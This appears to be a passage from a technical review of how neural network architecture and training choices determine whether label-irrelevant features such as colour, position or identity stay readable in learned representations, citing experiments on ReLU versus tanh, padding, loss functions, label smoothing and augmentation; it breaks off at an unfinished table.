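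The probes still recover much more information than the labels provide. Knowing a person's gender can at most double the accuracy of the best guess at their identity, from 1.42% to 2.84%, but the probe reached 33.65%. In the Twitter data, the author also determines the label, assuming each author has one recorded age. In the health records, age group and the mortality index have a reported V of 0.149, and one would expect them to be related.

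Race in UTKFace is the closest to an irrelevant feature. Its reported V with gender is 0.035, and neither attribute determines the other. But race could still help a gender classifier if the visible signs of gender differ between groups. A feature can help in this way even when it is independent of the label, as the earlier example of red squares and blue circles showed. The Yelp author also has a low V, 0.033, but reviewers probably differ in how generously they score, so knowing the author could help predict the score.

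### Trying to remove the attribute

If the network needs a feature to compute the label, removing that feature should make it worse at the task. Song and Shmatikov tried two ways to remove features. In adversarial censoring, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, and the main network learns to prevent this. Information censoring penalizes information about the attribute and about the input in general.

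Adversarial censoring lowered a probe's accuracy on race from 62.18% to 53.28%, while gender accuracy barely changed, from 90.38% to 90.15%. Another network, trained to turn the censored representation back into an uncensored one, raised accuracy on race to 59.38%. Most of the information about race was therefore still present, in a form the first probe had missed. On PIPA, adversarial censoring lowered the probe's accuracy nearly to chance but cut accuracy on the task from 77.34% to 52.02%.

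Song and Shmatikov's scene results suggest that censoring can suppress overlearned attributes, although they conclude that it cannot. Information censoring reduced the accuracy of reading out scene type to 2.29%. Knowing the indoor/outdoor label could explain that accuracy by itself, since it can double the 1.37% accuracy of the best guess. Accuracy on the indoor/outdoor task fell only from 91.41% to 89.82%, so the last layer evidently did not need to preserve scene type, though earlier layers may have needed to compute it.

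At full strength, adversarial censoring of the first convolutional layer reduced gender accuracy on FaceScrub by 45 percentage points, while censoring either of the two fully connected layers reduced it by less than one. This is consistent with early layers computing features that help classify both gender and identity, but an overly strong adversary could also have disrupted training. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows more generally that if the input leaves some uncertainty about the label, any representation useful for the task must reveal something about other attributes, though not necessarily race or identity.

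### Where and when it arises

Song and Shmatikov used centred kernel alignment to compare networks trained on gender with networks trained on race or identity. The lower layers became similar very early in training. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers of the gender and identity networks were similar. They take this as a sign that different tasks lead to the same general features. But untrained networks also group images in partly the same way, so the early similarity may come as much from the architecture and the images as from learning.

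They conjecture that overlearning depends on how varied each class is. In one test, they trained gender classifiers on the faces of either 50 or 500 people, with the same total number of images. When the network was trained on 50 people, its representations stayed closer to their random starting point. So a more varied class, such as one containing both airplanes and dogs, may require more new features. They did not report whether identity was easier to read from the representations after training on 500 people, which would have tested the conjecture more directly.

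## How architecture changes which inputs count as similar

Two networks can learn the same labels from the same data and still differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Even the choice of activation function can determine whether training makes an irrelevant feature easier or harder to read.

### ReLU and tanh on the same task

Alleman and colleagues compared the two functions on the four-cluster task. They drew four cluster centres at random and added noise to produce individual inputs. The networks had one hidden layer and had to give two clusters one label and the other two the other label, as in the earlier example where airplanes and dogs share one label and cats and ships share the other. The researchers fixed the output weights at +1 or −1 and trained only the hidden weights, though training both gave essentially the same results. They simulated 20 networks with each function.

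Both ReLU and tanh networks learned the labels. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier could also read, with high accuracy, groupings that the networks had not learned, such as airplanes and cats against dogs and ships. That grouping is an irrelevant feature because it is independent of the label. During training, accuracy on such groupings rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks. The similarity matrices of the tanh networks also aligned more with the labels, while those of the ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs.

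The reason lies in how gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights w. Leaving out the step size, the change is

Δw = Σᵢ w_out · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · f′(w·xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ (1 or 0), ŷᵢ is the probability the network gives to label 1, w_out is the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. Each input moves the weights towards or away from itself, and the slope determines how strongly.

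Suppose the four centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, the neuron's output weight is +1, and the network still gives every input a probability of 0.5. The table shows how one step of size 1 changes the neuron's weighted sum for each input.

| Input | Label | Weighted sum | ReLU slope | Change with ReLU | tanh slope | Change with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.42 | +0.21 |
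| dog | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | +0.48 |
| cat | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| ship | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.21 |

The ReLU neuron responds more to airplanes and learns nothing about dogs, so the gap between its responses to the two grows from 1.2 to 1.7. The tanh neuron learns more from dogs than from airplanes because its slope is small where its response is already strong, so its gap shrinks to 0.93. After more steps, the tanh neuron responds positively to both airplanes and dogs and negatively to cats and ships.

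Some ReLU neurons become detectors for one cluster, but airplanes and dogs equally influence a neuron that starts out firing for both, so it learns the difference between the labels instead. In the simulations, ReLU networks ended up with a mixture of the two types of neuron, depending on the random starting weights, while almost all tanh neurons learned the difference between the labels.

Tanh networks behave differently from ReLU networks mainly because tanh levels off on both sides. Tanh is also nearly linear around zero, which could also have explained the difference, so Alleman and colleagues tested the two properties separately. When they capped ReLU at 1, it levelled off on both sides but kept its kink at zero, and the resulting networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect.

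### The same formula with shape and colour

Random clusters share no features, whereas a red square and a red circle share a colour. The formula gives a slightly different result for objects like these, as the following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows. Shape is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Squares have label 1, and a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on shape and 1 on colour.

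With ReLU, the neuron fires only for the two red objects. The red square raises the colour weight by 0.5 and the red circle lowers it by 0.5, so the colour weight stays at 1 while the shape weight grows. With tanh, all four objects affect the weights. The blue square and the red circle lower the colour weight more than the red square and the blue circle raise it, because tanh has a slope of 0.79 for the first pair and only 0.18 for the second. One step of size 1 lowers the colour weight by about 0.6 and raises the shape weight by about 0.97.

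In this example, tanh reduces the neuron's response to colour, while ReLU preserves it without strengthening it. That would fit Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, which found no enhancement in AlexNet and ResNet-50, since both use ReLU. The suppression they found must then have other causes.

### Class separation, noise and larger networks

Alleman and colleagues also varied how easily a straight boundary could separate the two labels. At one extreme was the exclusive-or problem, where the clusters sat on the corners of a square and each label occupied opposite corners. Here both tanh and ReLU networks kept the structure of the inputs. Once the labels were even slightly separable, tanh networks largely discarded that structure. ReLU networks changed gradually and kept clear traces of it at every setting.

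Noise in the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. Above a certain noise level, they switched abruptly from representing mainly the labels to preserving the inputs, and this level was higher when the labels were easier to separate. Noise had less effect on ReLU networks. A modest amount made their representations reflect the labels more, because some neurons that would have specialised in one cluster learned the difference between the labels instead.

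The contrast between tanh and ReLU held for tasks with 8 and 32 clusters. It also held, though its size varied, for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 that learned to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the ten classes merged into five labels. For the photographs, the researchers compared alignment and related measures rather than how readable groupings the networks had not learned were.

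### How many neurons represent the label

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) show in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that the activation function also affects how many neurons take part in the task. They calculate what a typical very wide network looks like among all those that fit the training data, rather than following one training run. Training for a long time with added noise produces samples of such networks.

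In linear networks, every neuron responds to all classes, but to different degrees. In networks with an S-shaped activation function that runs from 0 to 1, large groups of neurons respond to the same combination of classes. In ReLU networks, a few very active neurons each represent one class, and the others are largely unrelated to the task. In a simulation with 500 ReLU neurons and three classes, three neurons represented the classes.

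The similarity matrices nevertheless looked similar in all three cases. A similarity matrix adds up contributions from all neurons, so one very active neuron per class can produce the same matrix as hundreds of weakly active ones. Two layers can therefore represent the same inputs as similar even when their individual neurons respond quite differently.

This does not necessarily conflict with the difference in alignment between ReLU and tanh networks, because the inputs in these simulations were all at right angles to each other and had random labels. No two inputs shared a feature such as colour, so ReLU had no such structure to preserve. The theory also adjusts the strength of weight decay to the amount of training data, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky say is not common practice. The 497 neurons that did not encode the classes might preserve irrelevant features as a random layer does,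 but the researchers did not probe them for such features.

### Position from the edges of an image

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so one might expect its activations to show what is in a patch but not where the patch is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a single convolutional layer to predict the horizontal position of each point in the image from activations at five depths of the network.

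The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true position, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Input to the readout | Photographs | All-black image | All-white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| the image itself | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 activations | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

A blank image contains no information about position, so any such information must come from the network. It comes from zero padding, a border of zeros that convolutional layers add to keep their output the same size as their input. For example, if the input is a row of six white pixels, each with the value 1, and a filter adds each value to its two neighbours, then with a zero at each end the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. Applying the filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5, and a third time gives 13, 22, 26, 26, 22, 13. The border's effect spreads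 one pixel further inwards with each layer. These outputs are the same on the left and right, but a filter with unequal weights on its two sides can produce outputs that differ. Padding has the same effect on an all-black image once the neurons' biases make its activations nonzero.

The measurements fit this account. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.101 for activations at the first of the five depths to 0.657 at the last. When the researchers removed the padding from the trained VGG16, the correlation for all depths together fell from 0.742 to 0.381. This test is rough because the weights had been trained with padding, so removing it may have disrupted other things too. A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), reports that networks without padding do not encode position.

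The comparison with the raw image shows that the network adds position information, but it does not show that training is responsible. A padded network with random weights would also carry traces of the border, and the 2020 experiment did not test such a network. Adding padding to the readout, with no network below it, raised the correlation from 0.012 to 0.274.

Training seems to affect how much position information is available. On photographs, the correlation was 0.982 for a VGG network trained to label every pixel and 0.969 for one trained to find the most striking object, compared with 0.742 for the ImageNet classifier. The first two tasks require the network to locate things. Training the pixel-labelling network from scratch without padding lowered its score from 23.1% to 12.3%. For a classifier, position may be irrelevant, or it may be a useful clue. Birds, for example, often appear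 in the sky. The 2021 follow-up found that position information can help or hurt performance on real tasks.

### Pooling, full connections and attention

Islam et al. measured the position of a point in the image rather than the position of an object. Whether a network treats a square on the left as similar to a square on the right depends largely on what comes after the convolutions.

Moving the square shifts the pattern of activations but hardly changes it, apart from effects of the border and of reducing the image's resolution. Global average pooling then discards most of the position information, so the two images have nearly the same representation, even with random weights and whatever the labels are. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so the same two images can produce quite different activations, and the network must then learn in training to treat them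 as similar.

An attention layer, the main component of a vision transformer, updates the token for each patch with a weighted average of information from all patches, using weights computed from the patches themselves. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that attention layers can act like convolutions but do not have to. Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so vision transformers usually receive position as an input, through a code added to each token, whereas a convolutional network has to derive position from the border.

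*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that representations are more uniform across layers in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. The paper attributes this mainly to attention, which combines information from the whole image in early layers, and to residual connections, which carry features strongly from lower to higher layers. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a colour component of 1 in the input stays at 1 unless the block changes it. Without a residual connection, a layer has to recompute the colour component to keep it.

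This makes it easier for irrelevant features to reach the final layers of a transformer. But ResNets also have residual connections, so the difference is one of degree. Uniform layers also don't necessarily encode many irrelevant features, since they could all encode colour equally poorly. A direct comparison would probe both architectures for the same irrelevant feature, before and after training.

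*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) also found that the two architectures progress at different rates. Roughly the first 25 layers of a ResNet-50 were most similar to the first few layers of a small vision transformer. In all four pairs of models the researchers compared, similarity was highest in the early layers, declined with depth and rose slightly near the output.

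### Depth and width

Later layers usually reflect the labels more and the inputs less. When Alleman and colleagues trained networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers on one of their 32-cluster tasks, alignment with the labels rose from layer to layer and alignment with the inputs fell. The last layers of tanh networks were more aligned with the labels than those of ReLU networks.

For linear networks, van Meegen and Sompolinsky derive a formula that shows how a layer can become more aligned with the labels without losing anything. If K₀ is the similarity matrix of the inputs, the matrix for layer ℓ of L is

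K_ℓ = K₀ + P^(−(1 − ℓ/L)) · (a term that depends on the labels)

where P is the number of training inputs. With two hidden layers and 200 training inputs, the factor in front of the label term is about 0.07 in the first layer and 1 in the second. K₀ is the same in every layer. Colour therefore contributes as much to the similarities in the last layer as it does in the first, but its share shrinks because the label term grows.

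This result depends on the noise that the theory includes in training. The noise keeps weights that the loss does not constrain at their random size. Weight decay without noise would shrink these weights and therefore K₀. The formula is also exact only for very wide linear networks.

There is little evidence on whether deeper networks discard more than shallow ones. Hermann and Lampinen found a decline across AlexNet's upper layers, but those layers were also narrow, so depth may not be the cause. A clean test would change only the number of layers and probe each trained network and its untrained baseline for the same feature.

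Greater width should help a layer preserve irrelevant features because it adds directions that the loss does not act on directly. The ReLU theory also supports this, since the number of neurons that represent classes stays small as the layer grows, leaving more neurons that do not represent classes. Neither argument guarantees that the additional neurons encode colour.

### Availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reports how depth and activation function affect which features a network uses. The researchers gave networks two features that each predicted a binary label. They placed each feature along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied it by a scale, treating features with a larger scale as more available.

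In one test, the first feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the second matched it 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale. Networks relied on the second feature more than an ideal classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. In a related test with equally reliable features, ReLU and tanh networks showed a larger bias than linear ones. These results are averages over 10 runs.

The paper also gives an approximate theory for wide networks with one hidden layer. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product of scale and μ has more influence, where μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on that feature. A feature that is 90% accurate has μ = 1.28 and one that is 85% accurate has μ = 1.04, so the less accurate feature should have more influence once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. In a linear network, scale has no such effect.

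Size in an image has a similar effect. A ResNet-18 learned to classify images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, giving it four times the availability of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable clue.

These results do not automatically extend to irrelevant features. Both features always predicted the label, and the researchers measured which one the network used, not what a probe could read from its layers. The theory also assumes that features vary little within each class, so a feature with μ = 0 would hardly vary at all. Availability may also depend on the labels, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that its measure of a shortcut's availability increased with the shortcut's correlation with the label. The availability measured for a useful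 feature may therefore be too high for the same feature when it is irrelevant.

### Concepts in ResNet-50 but not in ResNet-18

Kondapaneni and colleagues developed a way to find what one network represents that another does not. For each class, they cut images into patches and split the first network's activations into ten patterns, which they call concepts. They then fitted a linear regression that uses the second network's activations to predict how strongly each patch activates a concept, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. A low correlation between predicted and actual strength means that the second network does not represent the concept in a form this regression can find.

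They compared the layer before the output in a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. For rugby balls, the ResNet-50 had a concept that combined the ball with a player's arms, which the regression could not reproduce from the ResNet-18. The regression's approximation responded too strongly to close-ups of balls and to players' legs, and too weakly to balls and limbs together. For volleyball, the concept it could not reproduce covered players in action, especially hands and arms near the net. The regression approximated this concept by combining ResNet-18 neurons that responded to nets, balls in the air and players near nets.

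Neither network had labels for arms or hands, so the ResNet-50 had learned distinctions that were not in its labels. But arms around a ball may help identify a rugby ball, so this is a poor example of an irrelevant feature. In another test, across several pairs of models, the researchers replaced the actual strength of a concept with the predicted strength and measured how the network's output changed. For important concepts, worse predictions changed the output more, so the networks used at least some of what the comparison found.

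The comparison does not show that greater depth produced these concepts, because a ResNet-50 also has a wider final layer than a ResNet-18 and classifies images more accurately. Chance differences between training runs are a less likely explanation, since two ResNet-18s trained on bird photographs from different random seeds had very similar concepts. The ResNet-18 could also encode the missing concepts in earlier layers or in a nonlinear form.

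A control experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing an irrelevant feature. The researchers trained two ResNet-18s on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square at a random position. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it was irrelevant. The first network developed a concept for the square. The regression could not predict this concept from the second network's last hidden layer (the correlation was close to zero), but it predicted two other eider concepts well.

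This is stronger suppression than Hermann and Lampinen found for colour, shape and texture. But the penalty on the regression weights could hide a faint signal. The researchers also did not train a probe to detect the square directly or compare the result with one from an untrained network. The square was small, so pooling over the whole image may have diluted it before training had any effect.

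## How the training procedure changes what is kept

The size of the starting weights, the loss function and the order of training tasks can change how strongly a network encodes an irrelevant feature such as colour, even when the architecture stays the same.

### Small and large starting weights

A network can learn a task mainly by adjusting its output weights, which is called lazy training, or it can also reshape its hidden layers, which is called rich training. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews evidence on both. Lazy training happens when the starting weights are large, and the error falls quickly while the hidden layers barely change. Rich training happens when the starting weights are small. It is slower, often with plateaus in the loss, and it organises the hidden layers around the task.

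After lazy training, colour should be about as readable as in the untrained network, because the hidden layers are still close to random. The effect of rich training can be shown by extending the earlier example, in which colour passes through one hidden weight a and one output weight w, with a separate path of the same kind for shape. Suppose the squared-error loss is lowest when wa is 1 for shape and 0 for colour, and w starts at 0.3 times a in both paths. As before, a² − w² stays constant in each path during training.

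| | Small starting weights | Large starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight at the start, for both features | 0.1 | 3 |
| Hidden weight on shape after training | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| Hidden weight on colour after training | 0.095 | 2.86 |
| Alignment of the hidden layer with the label | above 0.999 | 0.71 |

The colour signal shrinks by only 5% in both networks, but the shape signal grows tenfold in the network with small weights and hardly changes in the other. Rich training can therefore leave colour with almost no effect on the learned similarity, even though colour can still be read out.

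Flesch and colleagues trained networks on images of a blurred blob at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. The networks had to report the horizontal position in one context and the vertical position in the other. After lazy training, the hidden layer reproduced the five-by-five grid of positions, whereas after rich training it compressed the grid along whichever axis was irrelevant in the current context. Networks that started with smaller weights compressed the grid more.

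People learned a similar task with pictures of trees, in which leaf density mattered in one context and branch density in the other. Activity in their early visual cortex resembled the uncompressed grid, while activity in parts of their parietal and prefrontal cortex resembled the compressed one.

Each position in the blob task was relevant in one of the two contexts, so the network could not permanently discard either. Colour is never relevant in the shape task, so a network might treat it differently. The results also describe distances between representations, not how easily a probe could read each position.

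The task also affects a network's representations, as does the size of the starting weights. Flesch and colleagues cite a comparison of recurrent networks in which tasks that required different responses to the same input in different contexts produced structured representations, while tasks without this requirement left them random and unstructured.

### More than two kinds of training

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that "rich" training covers several kinds of change that researchers should distinguish. Chou, Le and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on small photographs and varied how fast the hidden layers learned relative to the output weights. Test accuracy rose during both lazy and rich training, so accuracy alone does not show whether training was lazy or rich.

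Their main measure is manifold capacity. To calculate it, they treat the representations of each class as a cloud of points, assign the classes at random to two groups, and project the clouds onto a random set of dimensions. Capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate the groups. If ten classes need 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.5. In VGG-11, capacity increased more when training was richer.

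Chou and colleagues also give an approximate formula for capacity:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is the radius of a typical cloud divided by its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the cloud varies. A radius of 1 with 4 dimensions gives a capacity of 0.5, and so does a radius of 0.5 with 10 dimensions. The second cloud is tighter, but it has more dimensions in which red and blue squares could differ. Two networks that are equally rich by this measure could therefore encode colour differently.

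### Losses that separate the classes more

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared nine loss functions and related training methods in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained eight ResNet-50s with each method on ImageNet, froze the networks, and then trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to classify photographs from other datasets, such as images of food dishes and car models.

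They also measured how strongly the layer separated the ImageNet classes:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their representations. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as any others, and 1 if the representations within each class all point in the same direction. (This R² is unrelated to the radius R above.) The table shows six of the nine methods, with accuracies in per cent.

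| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Accuracy on food | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Dropout on the last hidden layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

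Of the nine training methods compared, ordinary softmax cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best features for most of the other datasets. Methods that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy on the other datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

The more tightly each class clusters, the smaller the share of variation that irrelevant features can account for. If colour is independent of the class, its contribution to the variation lies within classes. With balanced data and representations scaled to the same length, colour can therefore account for at most the within-class share of the total variation, 1 − R². This limit is about 65% for softmax cross-entropy and 16% for squared error.

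This alone does not make colour harder to read. If all variation within classes shrinks by the same factor, a probe works as well as before, as in the earlier neural collapse example. The steep fall in accuracy on cars suggests that some distinctions became noisier, disappeared or took a form that a linear classifier could not use.

The nine methods differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one setting of a single loss. Cosine softmax scores each class using the angle between the representation and the class's weight vector, then divides that score by a temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but raised class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%. Changing the training loss can therefore reduce what a linear classifier recovers from a layer without changing accuracy on the original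 task.

These effects were concentrated near the output. Measured by centred kernel alignment, the losses produced similar representations in the first two thirds of the network and consistently different ones only in the last third, so the choice of loss may matter little for how early layers encode colour. When the researchers retrained the whole network on each new collection, networks first trained with softmax cross-entropy reached an average accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 86.4% for those first trained with the best alternatives.

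The experiment did not probe for any feature independent of the ImageNet label. Car models may be finer distinctions within ImageNet's vehicle classes. Greater separation did not always hurt performance on new tasks. A slight increase helped on a collection of cats and dogs, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for every other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is a small number. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5.

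A network might give two photographs of airplanes a score of 10 for "airplane", but give the first a score of 3 for "bird" and the second a score of 3 for "ship", with all other scores 0. With ordinary targets, the loss on each photograph is only about 0.001, so training does little to remove the difference between them. With smoothed targets, the gradient is zero only if the scores for all the incorrect classes are equal. Training therefore keeps pushing both photographs towards the same scores, which removes differences along the directions that affect the loss.

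Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted the activations of the last hidden layer on a plane through the output weight vectors of three classes. Training with label smoothing made the classes' broad clusters much tighter, even in an AlexNet whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically the same with smoothing (86.7%) as without it (86.8%). But the plot shows only directions that affect the class scores, so a feature such as colour could still vary along other directions.

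The researchers also tested whether label smoothing removes information that another network could use. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Because this comparison changed both dropout and smoothing, it does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

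An experiment on CIFAR-10 varied only label smoothing. Students of teachers trained on smoothed labels did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels. All students of a teacher trained on ordinary labels did better than those trained without a teacher.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much a network's scores reveal about which training image it was given. They took 300 images each of airplanes and dogs, randomly cropped and flipped them, and recorded the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" scores. The mutual information between the image and this difference would be ln 600, or about 6.4, if the difference identified every image, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it revealed only the class.

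The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then declined slowly, especially with label smoothing. Late in training it was slightly above ln 2. Label smoothing therefore seems to remove differences between individual images from the scores. But the estimate covers only one number computed from the hidden layer, and the layer itself could still encode the colour of the sky behind an airplane.

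### Random recolouring

Many training procedures use data augmentation, which alters each image at random, for example by cropping or recolouring it. If most squares in a training set are red, recolouring breaks the link between shape and colour and makes colour irrelevant. If shape and colour are already independent, recolouring adds little, because the network is already trained to give red and blue squares the same label. Kornblith and colleagues found that additional augmentation improved ImageNet accuracy without much change in class separation, so in supervised training it does not necessarily make the network group images of the same class more tightly.

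Augmentation has a more direct effect in self-supervised training, which uses no labels. In the contrastive version, a network sees two altered views of each image. The loss rewards it for giving them similar representations and for giving views of different images dissimilar ones. For one view u, a second view v⁺ of the same image and a view v⁻ of another image, a simple contrastive loss is

L = −ln [ e^(u·v⁺) / (e^(u·v⁺) + e^(u·v⁻)) ]

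Suppose one image shows a square, the other shows a circle, and they have the same colour half the time. The representation has a shape neuron with values ±1 and a colour neuron with values ±c. The table gives the average loss when the views keep the original colour and when each view gets a random colour.

| Strength of the colour neuron | Views keep their colour | Views get random colours |
|---|---|---|
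| c = 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| c = 1 | 0.073 | 0.241 |

When a network is trained to match views of the same image, and those views keep their colour, encoding colour lowers its loss even if colour isn't part of any label. If the views are randomly recoloured, colour no longer helps and sometimes makes the wrong image look more similar, so the network lowers its loss by ignoring it. Random shifts lead the network to ignore position for the same reason.

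In supervised training, the hidden layer can encode colour as long as the output weights cancel its effect on the classification. A self-supervised loss that compares the representations themselves can penalise encoding colour directly. But researchers often apply this loss to the output of a small extra network that they discard after training. The layer below it, which they keep, can still encode colour.

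The calculation predicts that self-supervised networks will preserve more irrelevant features than supervised ones when augmentation leaves those features unchanged. A good test would be to train the same architecture on Trifeature images using either shape labels or a contrastive loss, each with and without recolouring, and then probe all four networks for colour.

### What the network learned first

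In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann show that training history can affect a representation even when the effect can't be seen in accuracy. They trained networks to output several independent features at once, so every feature was relevant to the task, and measured how much of the variation in a layer each feature explained.

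In the simplest experiment, networks received 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. By the end of training, the networks identified both features perfectly on new data, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share grew while the networks were learning the hard feature, long after they had mastered the easy one. These results are averages over ten networks.

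The easy feature was simpler, and the networks also learned it first. To separate these two effects, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one. This narrowed but did not close the gap in how much variation the two features explained. A network can also encode a hard feature in many ways, since it can represent various combinations of the four inputs on the way to the answer. The gap disappeared when the networks had learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted the variation explained by all these combinations.

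Common features also explained more variation than rare ones. Some features were present in 50% of the inputs and others in 10%, and the networks again learned all of them perfectly. According to the paper, a common feature receives more gradient updates and is learned earlier. But part of the effect comes from the variance of a yes-or-no feature, which is p(1 − p), where p is its frequency, or 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Even if a network separated "present" from "absent" equally far for both features, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variation.

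The preference for easy features depended on the network and the training method. When convolutional networks learned colour, texture and shape together, colour explained the most variation in networks without residual connections. Shape explained the most in ResNets, although they also learned colour first. In the simpler networks, moderate dropout combined with the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature once training had converged.

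A feature that explains little variation can still be essential. When the researchers kept only the two largest directions of variation in one network, it identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to exceed chance on the hard feature. A researcher who inspects only the largest directions could therefore find an easy feature and miss a hard one that the network also uses.

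Path dependence may also affect whether a network keeps irrelevant features. A network that learns to name colours and then shapes might preserve more colour information than one that learns only shapes. The experiments do not test this, because the networks had to report every feature at the end of training.

### Traces of an earlier task

In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) studied recurrent networks that first learned different tasks and then the same final task. The networks' connections were simple enough that ten numbers, computed from inner products between weight vectors, described how the networks behaved and learned.

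Some of these numbers determine a network's activity and output. The others affect neither, but influence how the weights change in further training. In the nonlinear networks, three of the ten numbers had no effect on current behaviour.

Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks, with identical starting weights within each pair. One network in each pair learned to remember the sign of the latest input pulse, and the other learned to add up its input over time. Both then learned to imitate the same third network. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each network's first task from its ten numbers.

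Without noise, the classifier could identify the first task from either group of numbers, because training had left tiny differences even in those that determine behaviour. After the researchers added a little noise, it could do so only from the numbers that do not affect behaviour. The twins' weights therefore still contained information about their first task that was almost absent from their current behaviour.

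Linear networks did not retain such traces under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. When they learned one task, then another, then the first again, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values. This happened because such training conserves a matrix version of the a² − w² in the shape-and-colour example. Training with noisy labels or with Adam does not conserve it, so the weights can drift without changing the output.

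A probe on hidden activity could not detect these traces, because the relevant numbers do not affect that activity. A network can therefore carry information about its past without encoding it in its representation of the input. The evidence comes from simulations of the equations for the ten numbers, so larger networks may behave differently.

### Penalising extra information

Researchers can also train a network to remove information directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tests this on networks that predict named properties, or concepts, before predicting the label. Each part of the representation has to predict one concept, but the usual training doesn't prevent it from encoding other properties.

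For a yes-or-no concept, a penalty added during training grows with the squared distance between the relevant activation and a fixed value, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty therefore pushes the activations for two objects that share the concept towards the same value, even if the objects differ in orientation.

To measure the remaining information about a property N, the researchers trained one small nonlinear network to predict N from the concepts C, and another to predict it from the concepts and the representation Z together. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about N that Z removes:

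[ H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z) ] / H(N)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If N had two equally common values and the predictions were always equally confident, a score of 43% would correspond to an accuracy of about 86%.

The researchers applied the measure to two image datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The label in both was the object's shape. The irrelevant property was position on the vertical axis in MPI3D and orientation in Shapes3D. All figures are percentages.

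| Network | MPI3D, irrelevant information | MPI3D, task accuracy | Shapes3D, irrelevant information | Shapes3D, task accuracy |
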